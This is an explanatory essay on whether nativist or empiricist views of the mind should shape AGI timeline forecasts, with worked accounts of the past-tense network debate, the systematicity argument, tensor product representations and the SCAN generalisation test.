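# Nativist and empiricist views of the mind as a source of disagreement about AGI timelines

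## The two accounts of the mind and what they imply for forecasts

Nativism and empiricism are rival accounts of where human knowledge and ability come from. Nativists hold that much of it is innate or grows out of innate mental structure, some of which is specific to particular subjects such as grammar or physical objects. Empiricists hold that people acquire most of what they know from experience, through a few general learning mechanisms, and that little besides those mechanisms is innate. Philosophers have argued about this since Plato, and linguists and psychologists joined them in the twentieth century. The argument has also spread to artificial intelligence (AI), where researchers disagree about whether programs that learn nearly everything from data can reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning a machine able to do most of the cognitive work people can do. A person's "timeline"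 is their estimate of when AGI will arrive.

In *Moderate Empiricism and Machine Learning*, the philosopher Cameron Buckner (2023) writes that people's views on nature and nurture shape what they expect of deep learning, the family of methods behind today's AI. According to Buckner, empiricists think deep learning systems are on the verge of superintelligence, while nativists think they will never capture even the basics of human mentality because they lack the "startup software" that people are born with. This is a caricature of both camps, and Buckner cites no survey for it. Still, plenty of people do reason from one belief to the other, so it matters how much the first supports the second.

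### What nativists and empiricists disagree about

*In Defense of Nativism*, by Margolis and Laurence, argues that nativists and empiricists both believe in innate traits. Something has to explain why human beings learn about the world and rocks do not, and both camps generally take that something to be innate. Even the behaviourists, who explained what people do by conditioning and refused to talk about inner mental states, needed reflexes and drives for the conditioning to work on. The philosopher W. V. O. Quine described the behaviourist as "knowingly and cheerfully up to his neck in innate mechanisms".

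Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of deep learning, reaches the same conclusion with a regress argument. People learn some of their learning methods, such as spacing out practice or starting a book from its table of contents. But they must have used some earlier mechanism to learn those, and the chain has to stop somewhere. In *5 myths about learning and innateness*, Marcus (2022) therefore argues that at least one learning mechanism must be innate "on pain of infinite regress", and concludes that everyone who believes in learning is already a nativist. The regress argument is sound, but this conclusion defines "nativist" too broadly. If accepting one unlearned mechanism is enough, every behaviourist was a nativist, and the word no longer distinguishes between opposing views.

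Nativists and empiricists disagree about how many innate systems the mind has and how specialised those systems are. Margolis and Laurence use the term "acquisition base" for the psychological systems that ultimately explain how a person acquires everything else, and that the person did not acquire by any psychological process. Empiricists think the acquisition base is small and contains only domain-general systems, which serve learning of any kind. The same mechanisms pick up grammar and the fact that a hidden ball still exists. Nativists think the base contains general systems too, plus many domain-specific ones, each serving one subject. Empiricists can accept that adults have specialised systems, as long as general learning built them. Buckner illustrates the contrast between domain-specific and domain-general systems by imagining a module that responds only to flies and controls only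 the dart of a tongue, and a memory store that can record any experience.

Defined this way, the two views are regions on a continuum. The philosopher Jerry Fodor is at the far nativist end. He claimed that even concepts like CARBURETOR are innate, though Buckner suspects he said so to provoke. The linguist Noam Chomsky's proposals of the 1980s come next, with potentially hundreds of innate grammatical principles and settings. Psychologists who defend "core knowledge" are less nativist still, and posit only a handful of innate concepts, such as object, agent and number. Chomsky's later work reduces the language-specific part to perhaps a single operation for joining structures together. That is not very far from the view of John Locke, the classic empiricist, who denied innate ideas but assumed the mind has faculties such as memory.

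A person can also be nativist about language and empiricist about morality. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Language* observes that positions on different domains are logically independent, even though people who are nativist about one are often nativist about others. This matters for forecasting because knowing that someone is a nativist reveals very little about how many innate parts they think a mind needs, and a machine missing one part is in a different position from a machine missing two hundred.

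Nativism is also compatible with learning. An animal that eats something and soon falls ill will avoid that taste for a very long time. It learns the aversion from experience, but Marcus argues that it does so through an innate adaptation for learning exactly this kind of fact. Chomsky similarly proposed a "language acquisition device", a specialised mechanism that sets the grammar of a child's language from the speech the child hears.

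### From Locke to Chomsky

Locke opened the modern debate in 1690 with an attack on innate principles and ideas. He compared the mind at first to white paper and held that experience supplies all its materials. Gottfried Leibniz answered that the mind is more like a block of marble whose veins already mark out the figure of Hercules. He argued that the senses cannot be the only source of knowledge, because experience presents only particular cases, yet people know some general and necessary truths. Locke's side won the historical debate. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Historical Controversies Surrounding Innateness*, philosophers came to regard innate ideas as backward, unscientific and associated with discredited theology.

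Chomsky, who revived nativism, published a very influential attack in 1959 on the behaviourist B. F. Skinner's 1957 account of language as behaviour shaped by conditioning. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* reconstructs the positive case for nativism about language in three steps. First, a language is a system of rules that generates all of its sentences and nothing else. Second, every speaker mentally represents those rules. Third, the rules are so abstract, and the speech that children hear so patchy, that a child with only general learning abilities could not work them out (the "poverty of the stimulus"). Chomsky inferred that children start with innate information about language, which he called universal grammar. Developmental psychologists later applied the same form of argument to children's grasp of objects, number and other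 minds.

### Neural networks and what they start with

The machines in dispute are neural networks. A network consists of many simple units, called neurons by loose analogy with the brain, arranged in layers. Numbers enter at the first layer, each unit combines what it receives and passes a result forward, and the last layer gives the answer. Each connection between units has a strength, called its weight, and the weights determine what the network does. To find good weights, a training program gives the network an example, measures how wrong its answer is, adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error, and repeats this an enormous number of times. Nobody specifies what the units should detect. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, says that early layers in an image network may come to pick out edges and simple shapes, which deeper layers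 combine into faces or objects.

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Software first splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. OpenAI's GPT-4, for example, splits "metaphysics" into "met", "aph" and "ysics". *A Philosophical Introduction to Language Models* (Millière and Buckner, 2024) describes the training task, in which the model is given a sequence such as "The cat is on" and estimates which token is most likely to follow. Training then corrects the model towards the token that actually followed. The text comes from books, websites, academic articles and computer code. This first and largest stage of training is called pretraining. Nearly all current language models use a design called the transformer. Its central part, attention, lets the network weigh the other words in a passage when it processes a given word. When processing "it",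 for example, the network can draw on the earlier word that "it" refers to.

Neural networks, like babies, are not blank slates, even though the success of one general procedure for adjusting weights in producing grammar, facts and working software seems to strongly support empiricism. Every learner has an inductive bias, which is whatever makes it prefer one generalisation over others that fit the same data equally well. Given the sequence 2, 4, 8, a learner that looks for multiplication continues with 16, while one that looks at the gaps, which are 2 and then 4, continues with 14. Both answers fit the three numbers, so the preference has to come from the learner. *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence* (Marcus, 2018) ties this to the No Free Lunch theorem, a mathematical result that different learning algorithms generalise in different ways and none is best for every problem.

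Engineers choose some of these biases on purpose. The best-known example is convolution, which applies the same small pattern detector to every part of an image, so that a network that has learned to spot a pen stroke in one corner can spot it anywhere. In 1989 the computer scientist Yann LeCun found that a network with convolution recognised handwritten digits more accurately than a simpler one without it. *The Next Decade in AI* (2020), also by Marcus, calls convolution a "single innate prior" that has proven massively valuable. LeCun later argued that AI needs very little innate machinery, so a researcher can help build in a bias without being a nativist.

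The concept of inductive bias connects the two literatures. *Language acquisition* (2023), which compares the stages by which children and language models learn, suggests that one could understand universal grammar as an inductive bias in a model's architecture. On this view, nativists and empiricists disagree about how strong a learner's biases are and whether they apply to one subject or many.

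It doesn't become an easy question, as a quarrel over the game of Go makes clear. In 2017 the AI company DeepMind reported that its program AlphaGo Zero had reached superhuman play "starting *tabula rasa*", without human games to learn from. Marcus replied by writing cognition as a function of four variables:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

In Marcus's formula, *a* stands for innate algorithms, *r* for innate formats of representation, *k* for innate knowledge and *e* for experience. A true blank slate would have *r* and *k* at zero and *a* close to it. AlphaGo Zero was not a blank slate in this sense, because its programmers had supplied the rules, the layout of the board, convolution, and a method for searching through trees of possible moves. Marcus concluded that the program owed its strength partly to this built-in structure. He compared it with an earlier DeepMind system for Atari games,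 which had no such search and no built-in rules. DeepMind had published no trial of that system on Go, so Marcus had to assume that it would have failed. Buckner objects to the formula itself, arguing that hardly any empiricist ever wanted those variables at zero. Both complaints seem fair, since DeepMind overstated how little it had built into the program, and almost no one holds the blank-slate view that Marcus describes.

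The same caution applies to language models. *The New Associationism* (2026) grants that learning from prediction errors is central to a remarkable range of AI systems, but argues that this success does not by itself show that the mechanism works without domain-specific structure or biases. Attention gives considerable structure to what a transformer learns. Even if a machine learned language using purely general mechanisms, that would show only that language can be learned that way, and how children learn it would remain an open question.

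### From a theory of the mind to a date

Someone who holds that the mind is richly structured at birth, and who therefore expects AGI to be far off, is relying on a good deal more than nativism. Written out, the argument needs four premises:

1. Human competence depends on rich innate structure.
2. AGI needs equivalent structure.
3. Current methods neither have this structure nor can acquire it.
4. Supplying it will take a long time.

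Only premise 1 is nativism. It is a claim about people, and the evidence for it comes from infants, animals and the world's languages. Premise 2 concerns what any general intelligence requires, including one with a different body and history and far more text to read. Premise 3 is about a particular set of engineering techniques, so it could be true one year and false a few years later. Premise 4 is a forecast about research, and experiments on infants don't bear on it directly. The argument needs all four premises to be true. Someone who gives each one an 80% chance, assuming the earlier ones are true, should give all four together only about a 41% chance.

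Marcus, a strongly committed nativist, takes it as established in his 2018 paper that humans are born with significant innate machinery, but he calls it an open empirical question whether AGI requires anything similar. Some of what nativists attribute to people, such as machinery for choosing a mate, would presumably be of no use to an artificial intelligence.

The second premise also has a strong and a weak reading. Long (2024), in *Nativism and empiricism in artificial intelligence*, distinguishes whether building in domain-specific structure is the only possible way to reach human-level AI from whether it is the most practical way, and answers no to both. If it is the only way, a field that refuses to build in such structure will never reach human-level AI. If it is merely the most practical way, the field may still get there through brute-force learning, but would need more resources,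 and the forecast then depends on how much people are willing to commit.

Published versions of the argument tend not to give a date. Long and Asya Bergal earlier compiled AI Impacts' *Evidence against current methods leading to human level artificial intelligence*, a list of arguments that present techniques will fall short. Its entry on innate knowledge is the argument that intelligence relies on prior knowledge that it is not currently feasible to instil by learning, recreate by artificial evolution, or write in by hand. This covers the first three premises but not Premise 4. If the entry is right, AGI requires a qualitatively new idea, and finding one could take two years or fifty.

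Empiricists can use the same form of argument to conclude that AGI is near. The premises are that human competence comes mostly from a few general learning mechanisms working on experience, that a machine with comparable mechanisms and enough experience would reach comparable competence, that current methods already supply such mechanisms, and that the remaining computation and data will arrive soon. Alan Turing sketched the beginning of this argument in 1950, in a passage that Buckner quotes. He compared the child's brain to a newly bought notebook and hoped that it contained "so little mechanism" that something like it would be easy to program, with education supplying the rest.

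In this argument too, only the opening claim is about the mind, and a forecaster can make the argument without it. In 2019 Richard Sutton, a leading figure in reinforcement learning (training by reward), concluded from seventy years of AI research that "general methods that leverage computation are ultimately the most effective". AI100's *Gathering Strength, Gathering Storms* (2021) quotes this as the "nurture" side of the debate. Sutton's examples are chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, and they would support his conclusion equally well if every child were born knowing universal grammar. An empiricist who does start from the child still has to defend Turing's last step, because a small mechanism can be very hard to find. The transformer, for example, dates from 2017, 67 years after Turing was writing.

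## Learning the past tense without built-in rules

In *On Learning the Past Tenses of English Verbs* (1986), the psychologists David Rumelhart and James McClelland described a small learning mechanism of this kind, a neural network that learned to turn "look" into "looked" and "go" into "went" and made some of the same mistakes as children along the way. They chose the past tense because it was a standard example of children learning a rule. In 1958 Jean Berko had given children made-up verbs such as "rick", and the children often supplied "ricked", which they could not have copied from anyone. Children also say "goed" and "comed", often after a period of saying "went" and "came" correctly. The usual explanation was that children discover the rule "add -ed" and then apply it too widely.

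Rumelhart and McClelland replied that behaviour can follow a rule even if the mechanism contains no statement of the rule. A honeycomb has a regular pattern because balls of wax press against each other, even though the wax contains no description of it. This idea is central to connectionism, the programme of explaining thought with networks of simple units whose connection strengths change with learning.

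### From the sound of a verb to its past tense

The network takes the sound of a verb's stem as input and produces the sound of a past form. Its units are either on or off and have no order, so they can't directly represent the order of sounds in a word. Rumelhart and McClelland got around this by cutting each word into overlapping triples of sounds, with # marking the edge of the word. Written roughly as it sounds, "look" becomes #lu, luk and uk#, while "looked" becomes #lu, luk, ukt and kt#.

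With 35 sounds there are 42,875 possible triples, and a network with one unit for each would need about two billion connections. So the units stand for triples of sound features instead. For the k-ay-m in the middle of "came", one unit stands for "sound made at the back of the mouth, then a vowel, then a sound made at the front". Each triple of sounds switches on 16 units. Similar-sounding words share many of them, so what the network learns about one verb carries over to others. Rumelhart and McClelland strengthened this effect by "blurring" the code, also switching on most of the units that differed from a correct one only in the feature for the first or last sound. The network had 460 input units and 460 output units, with a weight on each of the 211,600 connections between them.

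To produce a past form, each output unit *i* adds up the weights coming from the input units that are on:

net_i = Σ_j a_j × w_ij

Here *a_j* is 1 if input unit *j* is on and 0 if it is off, and *w_ij* is the weight between the two units. The output unit then comes on with probability

p = 1 / (1 + e^(−(net_i − θ_i)/T))

where *θ_i* is the unit's threshold and *T*, which was 200 in the verb simulations, sets how random the response is. Finally, a separate decoding program looks for the word that best fits the output units that came on.

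The model learns through one simple correction. If an output unit is off when it should be on, the training program adds 1 to the weight from every active input unit and subtracts 1 from the output unit's threshold. If the unit is on when it should be off, the program does the opposite.

All the weights start at zero, so at first every output unit comes on half the time. For "look", one of the output units that should come on represents a feature of the final t in "looked". If "look" switches on 100 input units and this output unit stays off, the correction raises net_i by 100 and lowers the threshold by 1. The next time the network receives "look", the unit has a 1/(1 + e^(−101/200)) chance of coming on, or about 62%. After six such corrections, the chance is about 95%. The corrections also raise the chance for "cook" and "hook", which share many input units with "look", even if the network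 has never received either word.

The network learns "go" by the same procedure, but training on other verbs helps much less. The triples for "go" (#go and go#) have to produce the triples for "went" (#we, wen, ent and nt#), and the two sets have nothing in common. Almost every other verb keeps most of its stem, and most verbs add a t or d, so the corrections for those verbs push the shared weights towards "goed". Rumelhart and McClelland found that "go" and "went" were the hardest pair for the network to learn.

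### The dip and the unseen verbs

Rumelhart and McClelland first trained the network on ten very common verbs, going through the list ten times. Eight were irregular, including "go", "come" and "take", and two, "look" and "live", were regular. They then added 410 less common verbs, 334 of them regular, and ran the network through all 420 another 190 times. They chose this order because they reasoned that children learn the most common verbs first and that their vocabulary then grows very quickly.

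By the end of the first phase, the network did quite well on all ten verbs. When it began training on the long list, its performance on the irregular ones dropped. To identify the errors, Rumelhart and McClelland scored four candidates for each verb by how well they matched the active output units. For "give", the candidates were "gave", "give", "gived" and "gaved". From about the 11th pass to the 30th, the two forms with an added -ed together outscored the correct one. After that, the correct form consistently scored higher. Performance on the irregular verbs followed the U-shaped curve that psychologists had described in children, although nobody had programmed the network to switch from memorising to using a rule.

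A toy version with eight input and eight output units makes the cause easier to see. The network learned an exception to a rule quite well when the exception was one of only two patterns in training. Rumelhart and McClelland then trained it on 18 patterns, 17 of which followed the rule. After ten passes, the network applied the rule to the exception too. After 40, it still got the exception wrong more than half the time, and after 500 it was nearly always right. Early on, most corrections to the weights come from the regular patterns and outweigh those from the exception. Once the regular patterns produce few errors, most of the remaining corrections come from the exception, and the weights slowly adjust to fit it.

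The network also matched some finer details of children's speech. It tended to leave verbs ending in t or d unchanged, as preschoolers do, and errors like "wented" became more common relative to errors like "goed" as training went on.

Rumelhart and McClelland then tested the network on 86 verbs it had never received, and it got over 90% of the sound features right. In a stricter test, the decoding program could assemble any string of sounds, and they counted every candidate that scored above 0.2 on a scale from 0 to 1. For 48 of the 72 new regular verbs, the correct past tense was the only candidate above that threshold. The network also produced "wept" for "weep" and "clung" for "cling", although "weeped" and "clinged" passed too.

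### Pinker and Prince's objections

In *On Language and Connectionism* (1988), Steven Pinker and Alan Prince called the model a tour de force but argued that it was wrong about children and English.

They traced the dip to the training list. Regular verbs made up 20% of the list in the first phase and 80% in the second, and the errors began exactly at the switch. Pinker and Prince looked for a similar shift in Adam, Eve and Sarah, three children whose speech the psychologist Roger Brown had recorded. About half of each child's verbs were regular, both before and after the errors began. Plurals are a better test, because most common nouns are regular from the start. Adam still said "feet" nine times in the recordings before his first "foots", at three years and nine months. This is strong evidence against Rumelhart and McClelland's explanation of the dip, though it leaves open whether a different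 network could do better. Pinker and Prince also sketched a simple rule-learning program that strengthens a rule with every example. They showed that it too could start to get irregular verbs wrong after getting them right, so a U-shaped curve alone can't show whether a learner uses rules.

Their second criticism was that the sound code loses distinctions that languages make. In the Australian language Oykangand, "albal" means "straight" and "albalbal" means "ramrod straight". Both words contain the same five triples (#al, alb, lba, bal and al#), so the code represents them identically. "Slit" and "silt" have no triples in common, even though they sound alike to people. Because the network receives only sounds, it can't give "ring" and "wring" different past tenses ("rang" and "wrung"). With this code, the network can also learn to reverse every word as easily as to repeat it, but no human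 language forms words by reversing them.

The network also produced odd blends, such as "membled" for "mail", "toureder" for "tour" and "squawked" for "squat". For six verbs, including "jump" and "soak", no candidate reached the threshold. Pinker and Prince counted 24 failures among the 72 new regular verbs. That count is harsh, because for 12 of the 24 the correct form also passed the threshold, as "mailed" did alongside "membled". On the most generous count, which treats those 12 as successes, the network got 60 of the 72 right. Rumelhart and McClelland pointed out that the children in Berko's study gave the regular form of her made-up verbs only 51% of the time. But English-speaking adults can form the past tense of "soak", and a theory of how people learn the past tense has to explain what adults can do.

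Pinker and Prince thought the deeper cause of the failures was that nothing in the network represents "any verb stem". The network learns only about particular sounds, so it may respond only weakly to a new verb that sounds unlike those in its training list. A rule that adds -d to a stem applies to every stem, however strange it sounds.

They proposed that people use both memory and a rule. Speakers memorise irregular forms, and families such as "sing/sang" and "ring/rang" survive partly because similar forms are easier to remember. For every other verb, speakers add -d to the stem. General habits of English pronunciation then turn the d into a t in "walked" and put a vowel before it in "patted". These habits aren't specific to the past tense. The same three endings appear in "hooked", "horned" and "one-handed", which come from nouns, and plurals and possessives follow a parallel pattern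 with s and z. If a separate network handled each of these endings, children would have to learn the same pattern about eleven times. On this account, speakers use the rule for "look" because they find no irregular past tense in memory, but for "go" they find "went", which blocks "goed". Pinker's *Words and Rules* later presented associative memory and symbol-manipulating rules as two distinct mechanisms behind language in general.

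The two sides therefore disagree about what a child needs to learn "add -ed". They agree that the rule itself isn't innate, since children who grow up with Turkish never learn it. Pinker's account gives the child a mechanism for forming and testing rules, and an innate stock of grammatical features for the rules to mark. Rumelhart and McClelland's network starts with every weight at zero, but they built in the sound code and its blurring, and they supplied each stem already paired with its past tense. In Marcus's formula, the two sides differ mostly over innate algorithms and formats of representation.

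### How often children say "goed"

In 1988 nobody had good figures on how often children make these errors. Psychologists including Pinker and Gary Marcus, then a graduate student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, later counted them. For *Overregularization* (1990), the first version of the study, Marcus, Ullman and colleagues searched transcripts of children's everyday conversation for the past tenses of irregular verbs. The linguist Geoffrey Sampson had objected that small samples of speech miss rare verbs, which are mostly regular. To address this, the researchers also estimated the children's full vocabularies with a capture-recapture method, like those ecologists use to count animals they can't all catch.

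The published version, *Overregularization in Language Acquisition* (1992), covers 83 children and 11,521 irregular past tenses. The median rate of errors such as "comed" was only 2.5%. Children used correct forms for a long period before their first error, so part of the U-shaped curve is real. Errors then continued at a low and fairly steady rate from the age of two into the school years, and never outnumbered the correct forms. In the 1986 network, the regularised forms were ahead of the correct ones for about 20 passes, so its dip was far deeper than the children's.

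The study also tested Rumelhart and McClelland's explanation. Errors did not increase with the number or share of regular verbs in the parents' speech, the child's speech or the child's vocabulary. The errors began at about the time children stopped saying things like "Yesterday I walk" and started to mark the past tense reliably. Marcus and colleagues concluded that children have both the rule and the irregular forms, but sometimes fail to retrieve a form like "went" in time and apply the rule instead, producing "goed". This explains why children make fewer errors on the irregular verbs that their parents use most.

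Some of the data also supported the connectionists. Irregular verbs were less prone to error when they sounded like other irregular verbs, as one would expect if people store them in a network-like memory. Similar-sounding regular verbs had no comparable effect on errors, which the study presented as evidence that regular forms come from a source other than this memory.

The low rate is open to dispute. Maratsos (2000), in *More Overregularizations After All*, argued that most children would have low overall rates even if they treated forms like "goed" as genuine alternatives, and found substantial periods of error in Adam, Sarah and a third child, Abe. An average can hide frequent errors on particular verbs. For example, a child who says "went" correctly 90 times and gets the past tense of "throw" wrong in five attempts out of ten has an overall error rate of 5%, but a rate of 50% for "throw".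 Still, the 1992 study's finding about the timing of the errors does not depend on the average being low.

### Later networks and made-up words

The two camps debated again in 2002. Pinker and Michael Ullman defended the words-and-rules theory in *The Past and Future of the Past Tense*, partly with evidence from patients. Some kinds of brain damage impair irregular forms more and others impair regular forms more, as one would expect if there are two mechanisms. McClelland and Patterson replied that if children learned a rule, they should acquire it suddenly and apply it regardless of a verb's sound or meaning. They read the evidence as showing that children learn regular inflection gradually and that sound and meaning both affect it, as one would expect from a network. The claim about sound conflicts with the 1992 finding that similar-sounding regular verbs do not influence how people inflect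 a verb. Pinker and Prince's illustrative 1988 program also weakens the argument about sudden learning, because it built up its rules gradually. Seidenberg and Plaut (2012), looking back after 25 years, found it unclear who had won, but thought the model's core ideas had spread widely through the study of language.

By then engineers had much better networks. Encoder-decoder networks, then common in machine translation, read a word one symbol at a time and produce the answer the same way, so they don't need triples. In *Recurrent Neural Networks in Linguistic Theory*, Kirov and Cotterell (2018) trained such networks on the past tense without simplifying the task, and concluded that most of Pinker and Prince's criticisms did not apply to them.

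A model can be good at English verbs without treating new verbs as people do, though, and made-up verbs can test for this. A verb like "spling" has no correct past tense, so some people will say "splinged" and others "splang" or "splung", and a good model of people should reproduce that spread. Corkery and colleagues (2019), in *Are We There Yet?*, looked more closely at Kirov and Cotterell's network on this task. The network's agreement with human answers varied between training runs, and even when they combined many runs, it matched those answers less well than an older rule-based model did.

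German plurals are a harder test because German has several plural endings and none covers most nouns. The ending -s is rare, yet speakers readily use it for new and unusual words. A learner that extends the most common pattern can manage in English, where that pattern is also the regular one, but will make mistakes in German. In 2020 Kate McCurdy, Sharon Goldwater and Adam Lopez asked German speakers for the plurals of made-up nouns and gave the same nouns to encoder-decoder networks. The networks extended the ending that speakers used most, but did not reproduce the variety in speakers' answers or their use of rarer endings for odd-sounding words.

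Large language models reopen the original question because they form new words fluently without being given rules for it. Hofmann and colleagues (2024), in *Derivational Morphology Reveals Analogical Generalization in Large Language Models*, studied how GPT-J, an open model from 2021, turns adjectives into nouns with -ness or -ity, as in "happiness" and "scarcity". They fitted two kinds of cognitive model to GPT-J's training data, one that learns rules and one that works by analogy with stored words, and compared their predictions for made-up adjectives with GPT-J's choices. Both kinds did equally well where English is regular, but the analogy model did much better where English varies. The frequency of individual words in the training data also mattered, even for regular forms, which would not happen under a rule that treats all stems alike. The study covers one fairly old model and a small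 part of English, but it suggests that a machine can become fluent at forming words in roughly the way Rumelhart and McClelland had in mind.

Later networks have largely overcome the objections about ability. Networks that read sounds in order can distinguish "albal" from "albalbal", and today's language models have no trouble with "soaked" or "toured". Distinguishing "ring" from "wring" required richer input, which models that read whole sentences have. The remaining objections are mostly about whether networks resemble people: when children start to make errors, how people vary on made-up words, and why no language reverses its words. A network that could learn to reverse words would be a poor model of a child, but that wouldn't make it worse at English.

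Replying in 1988 to questions from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, Pinker and Prince wrote that they had never claimed that such networks cannot learn the past tense in principle. They wanted to know how people learn it. Anyone who cites their critique as evidence that neural networks will hit a limit goes further than they did, and still has to show that a machine needs whatever mechanism people have. The results on German plurals hint at what that might be, since the networks did worst where the right pattern was not the most common one. The best candidate among the 1988 objections is that nothing in the network stands for "any stem", because a learner tied to familiar examples could have trouble with any new combination, in grammar or elsewhere.

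## Whether networks can recombine what they know

In 1988, Jerry Fodor and the cognitive scientist Zenon Pylyshyn turned the worry about new combinations into a general argument against connectionism in their paper *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They defended the classical theory of the mind, which holds that the mind is, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy puts it, something like a digital computer processing a symbolic language.

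Fodor and Pylyshyn began with the fact that anyone who can think that John loves the girl can also think that the girl loves John. They called this systematicity, and contrasted it with learning a language from a phrase book. A tourist could memorise the words for "Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat" and have no idea how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat. Native speakers don't have gaps like that, and Fodor and Pylyshyn were "prepared to bet" that most animals don't either. If you can teach an animal to choose the picture in which the square is larger than the triangle, you can probably teach it to choose the one in which the triangle is larger.

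There was already an argument for symbols based on productivity, the ability to understand an unlimited number of new sentences. Rumelhart and McClelland had rejected it, pointing out how badly people cope with sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved". Systematicity doesn't require anyone to have unlimited abilities, so it was harder for connectionists to deny. The argument goes like this:

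1. Thought is systematic. Anyone who can think one thought can also think others made from the same parts.
2. The best explanation is that thoughts have parts, as sentences do, and that mental processes respond to how the parts are arranged.
3. If a network's states lack such parts, the network leaves systematicity unexplained.
4. If a network's states do have such parts, the network is just a way of building a symbol system.

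Fodor and Pylyshyn concluded that connectionism either fails to explain thought or is not an alternative to the classical theory. The philosopher Brian McLaughlin was still defending this dilemma two decades later, in *Systematicity redux*.

To see the problem in premise 3, suppose a network represents "John loves Mary" by switching on three units, for John-as-subject, loves and Mary-as-object. For "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" it switches on six, but it would switch on the same six for "John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary." An engineer could add a unit for John-as-lover-of-Mary and one for every other such combination, but the network would then need roughly as many units as the language has sentences. The units for John-as-subject and John-as-object would also have nothing in common except the label, which would leave unexplained why anyone who has one also has the other.

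Fodor and Pylyshyn concede in premise 4 that networks can run symbol systems, since one could build a general-purpose computer out of connectionist units. But they argue that the symbols would then explain the thinking, and the network would only be the hardware.

These premises concern the format in which a mind holds its thoughts (*r* in Marcus's formula) and leave open whether that format is innate or learned, so none of them is nativist. But Fodor and Pylyshyn did connect the two disputes. In a passage that *The New Associationism* quotes, they contrasted the "Empiricist idea" that all learning is statistical inference by adjusting parameters with the "Rationalist idea" that some learning consists of framing and testing hypotheses. If they were right that adjusting parameters can't produce systematic thought, a machine that learns this way would have to learn each combination separately,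 and no amount of text would contain them all.

### Structure in a list of numbers

Some critics replied that Fodor and Pylyshyn overestimated how systematic people are, and others that they underestimated how systematic networks can be. Chater and Oaksford (1990), in *Autonomy, implementation and cognitive architecture*, objected that connectionists had already tried many ways of representing structure in networks, so structured representation could not be what divided the two sides.

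The best-known method came from the cognitive scientist Paul Smolensky. In *Analysis of distributed representation of constituent structure in connectionist systems*, he represented both things and the roles they play as vectors, or lists of numbers. The network binds each thing (the "filler") to its role by multiplying their numbers together, then adds up the results. Smolensky called this a tensor product representation.

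A tiny example shows how it works. Let John be (1, 2) and Mary (3, 1). Let the role of lover be (1, 1) and the role of loved one (1, −1). To bind a person to a role, multiply each of the person's numbers by each of the role's:

John as lover: (1×1, 1×1, 2×1, 2×1) = (1, 1, 2, 2)

Mary as loved one: (3×1, 3×−1, 1×1, 1×−1) = (3, −3, 1, −1)

Adding these gives the representation of "John loves Mary":

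(1, 1, 2, 2) + (3, −3, 1, −1) = (4, −2, 3, 1)

The first step in finding the lover is to split the result into the pairs (4, −2) and (3, 1). Multiplying each pair by the lover's numbers, (1, 1), and adding within the pair gives 2 and 4. Dividing these by 2, because 1² + 1² = 2, gives (1, 2), which is John. Using (1, −1) instead gives 6 and 2, which become (3, 1) after dividing by 2, and that is Mary. "Mary loves John" comes out as (4, 2, 3, −1), so the network can tell the two thoughts apart.

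The same vector for John goes into both sentences, and no unit stands for John-as-lover. The 4, for example, comes partly from John and partly from Mary. The method also avoids an explosion in the number of units. Two numbers per role are enough for two roles, and adding the verb as a third role would require a third number per role. When there are too many roles for the available numbers, accuracy declines gradually. Smolensky showed that the sound triples in the past-tense model are a version of the same scheme, with each sound as a filler and its neighbours as the role.

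Fodor and McLaughlin replied in 1990 that Smolensky had not shown why minds must be systematic. They considered systematicity a law that a theory of mind has to explain, and argued that nothing about networks in general requires them to use tensor products. Hadley doubted that any other existing connectionist system would do better if this objection defeats Smolensky's. Guarini defended Smolensky in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, arguing that tensor products can account for systematicity without implementing a classical system. Other connectionists proposed more networks, but *On being systematically connectionist* (1994) found it generally unclear whether any of them met the challenge.

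Fodor and McLaughlin's standard is so demanding that symbol systems have trouble meeting it too. A programmer can easily write a grammar that accepts "John loves the girl" and rejects "the girl loves John". To rule out such grammars, a classicist has to add that the mind's rules apply to whole categories, such as any noun phrase, and this extra assumption then provides most of the explanation.

Whether a network can be systematic is a separate question from whether its architecture explains why it must be. An engineer only needs systematicity to be possible. Smolensky's method shows that it is, but he chose the vectors and operations by hand, so it was still unclear whether a network would find anything similar through training.

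### The "jump" test

Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, tested whether networks can recombine what they know, using a miniature language called SCAN. Its 13 words form 20,910 commands, and a network must translate each one into a sequence of actions. Given "jump opposite left and walk thrice", it should turn left twice, jump, and walk three times. Lake and Baroni trained 180 versions of encoder-decoder networks, holding back different commands for the test each time.

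| Commands held back for the test | Best network's score |
|---|---|
| A random fifth of all commands | 99.8% |
| Every command that needs more than 22 actions | 20.8% |
| Every combination containing "turn left" | 90.3% |
| Every combination containing "jump" | 1.2% |

In the "jump" test, the networks trained many times on the command "jump" by itself, and on "walk", "run" and "look" in all their combinations, including "walk twice" and "run around left". They then had to carry out commands such as "jump twice". A person who knows what "jump" and "walk twice" mean would find this trivial. The network that did best across all the experiments got 0.08% of these commands right.

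The network scored high on "turn left" because the action of turning left also appears in the correct output for "walk left" and many other commands, so its training included many sequences containing that action. The jumping action appeared in training only as the output for the single word "jump". Even the successful networks made strange mistakes. One typical network correctly carried out "jump right and turn left twice" but failed on "jump right and turn left".

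Lake and Baroni then trained the network on some combinations with "jump". After 8 of them it got 38.3% of the others right, after 16 it got 77.8%, and after 32 it got 88.4%. The networks generalised gradually, while a learner that had found the rule should need no extra examples. Lake and Baroni suggested that this helps explain why networks need so much training data. They found a similar pattern in a small English-to-French translator. After 1,000 repetitions of "I am daxy" with its translation, it correctly translated only one of eight simple variations, such as "you are daxy". It got all eight right for "tired", which had appeared in 80 different constructions during training.

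The "jump" test is arguably unfair, because nothing in the training data shows that "jump" is the same kind of word as "walk". Lake and Baroni conceded that the task might be "too opaque" for a network, and *Jump to better conclusions* (2018) argued that SCAN does not necessarily test strong generalisation. João Loula, Baroni and Lake followed up with a test that used only words the network had already practised in other combinations. According to *Compositionality decomposed* (2019), they found considerably more systematic generalisation, but still concluded that the networks did not learn compositionally, meaning by working out the whole from its parts. Convolutional networks later did better on SCAN, though their errors followed no pattern suggesting that they had mastered a rule.

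### Practice on many small languages

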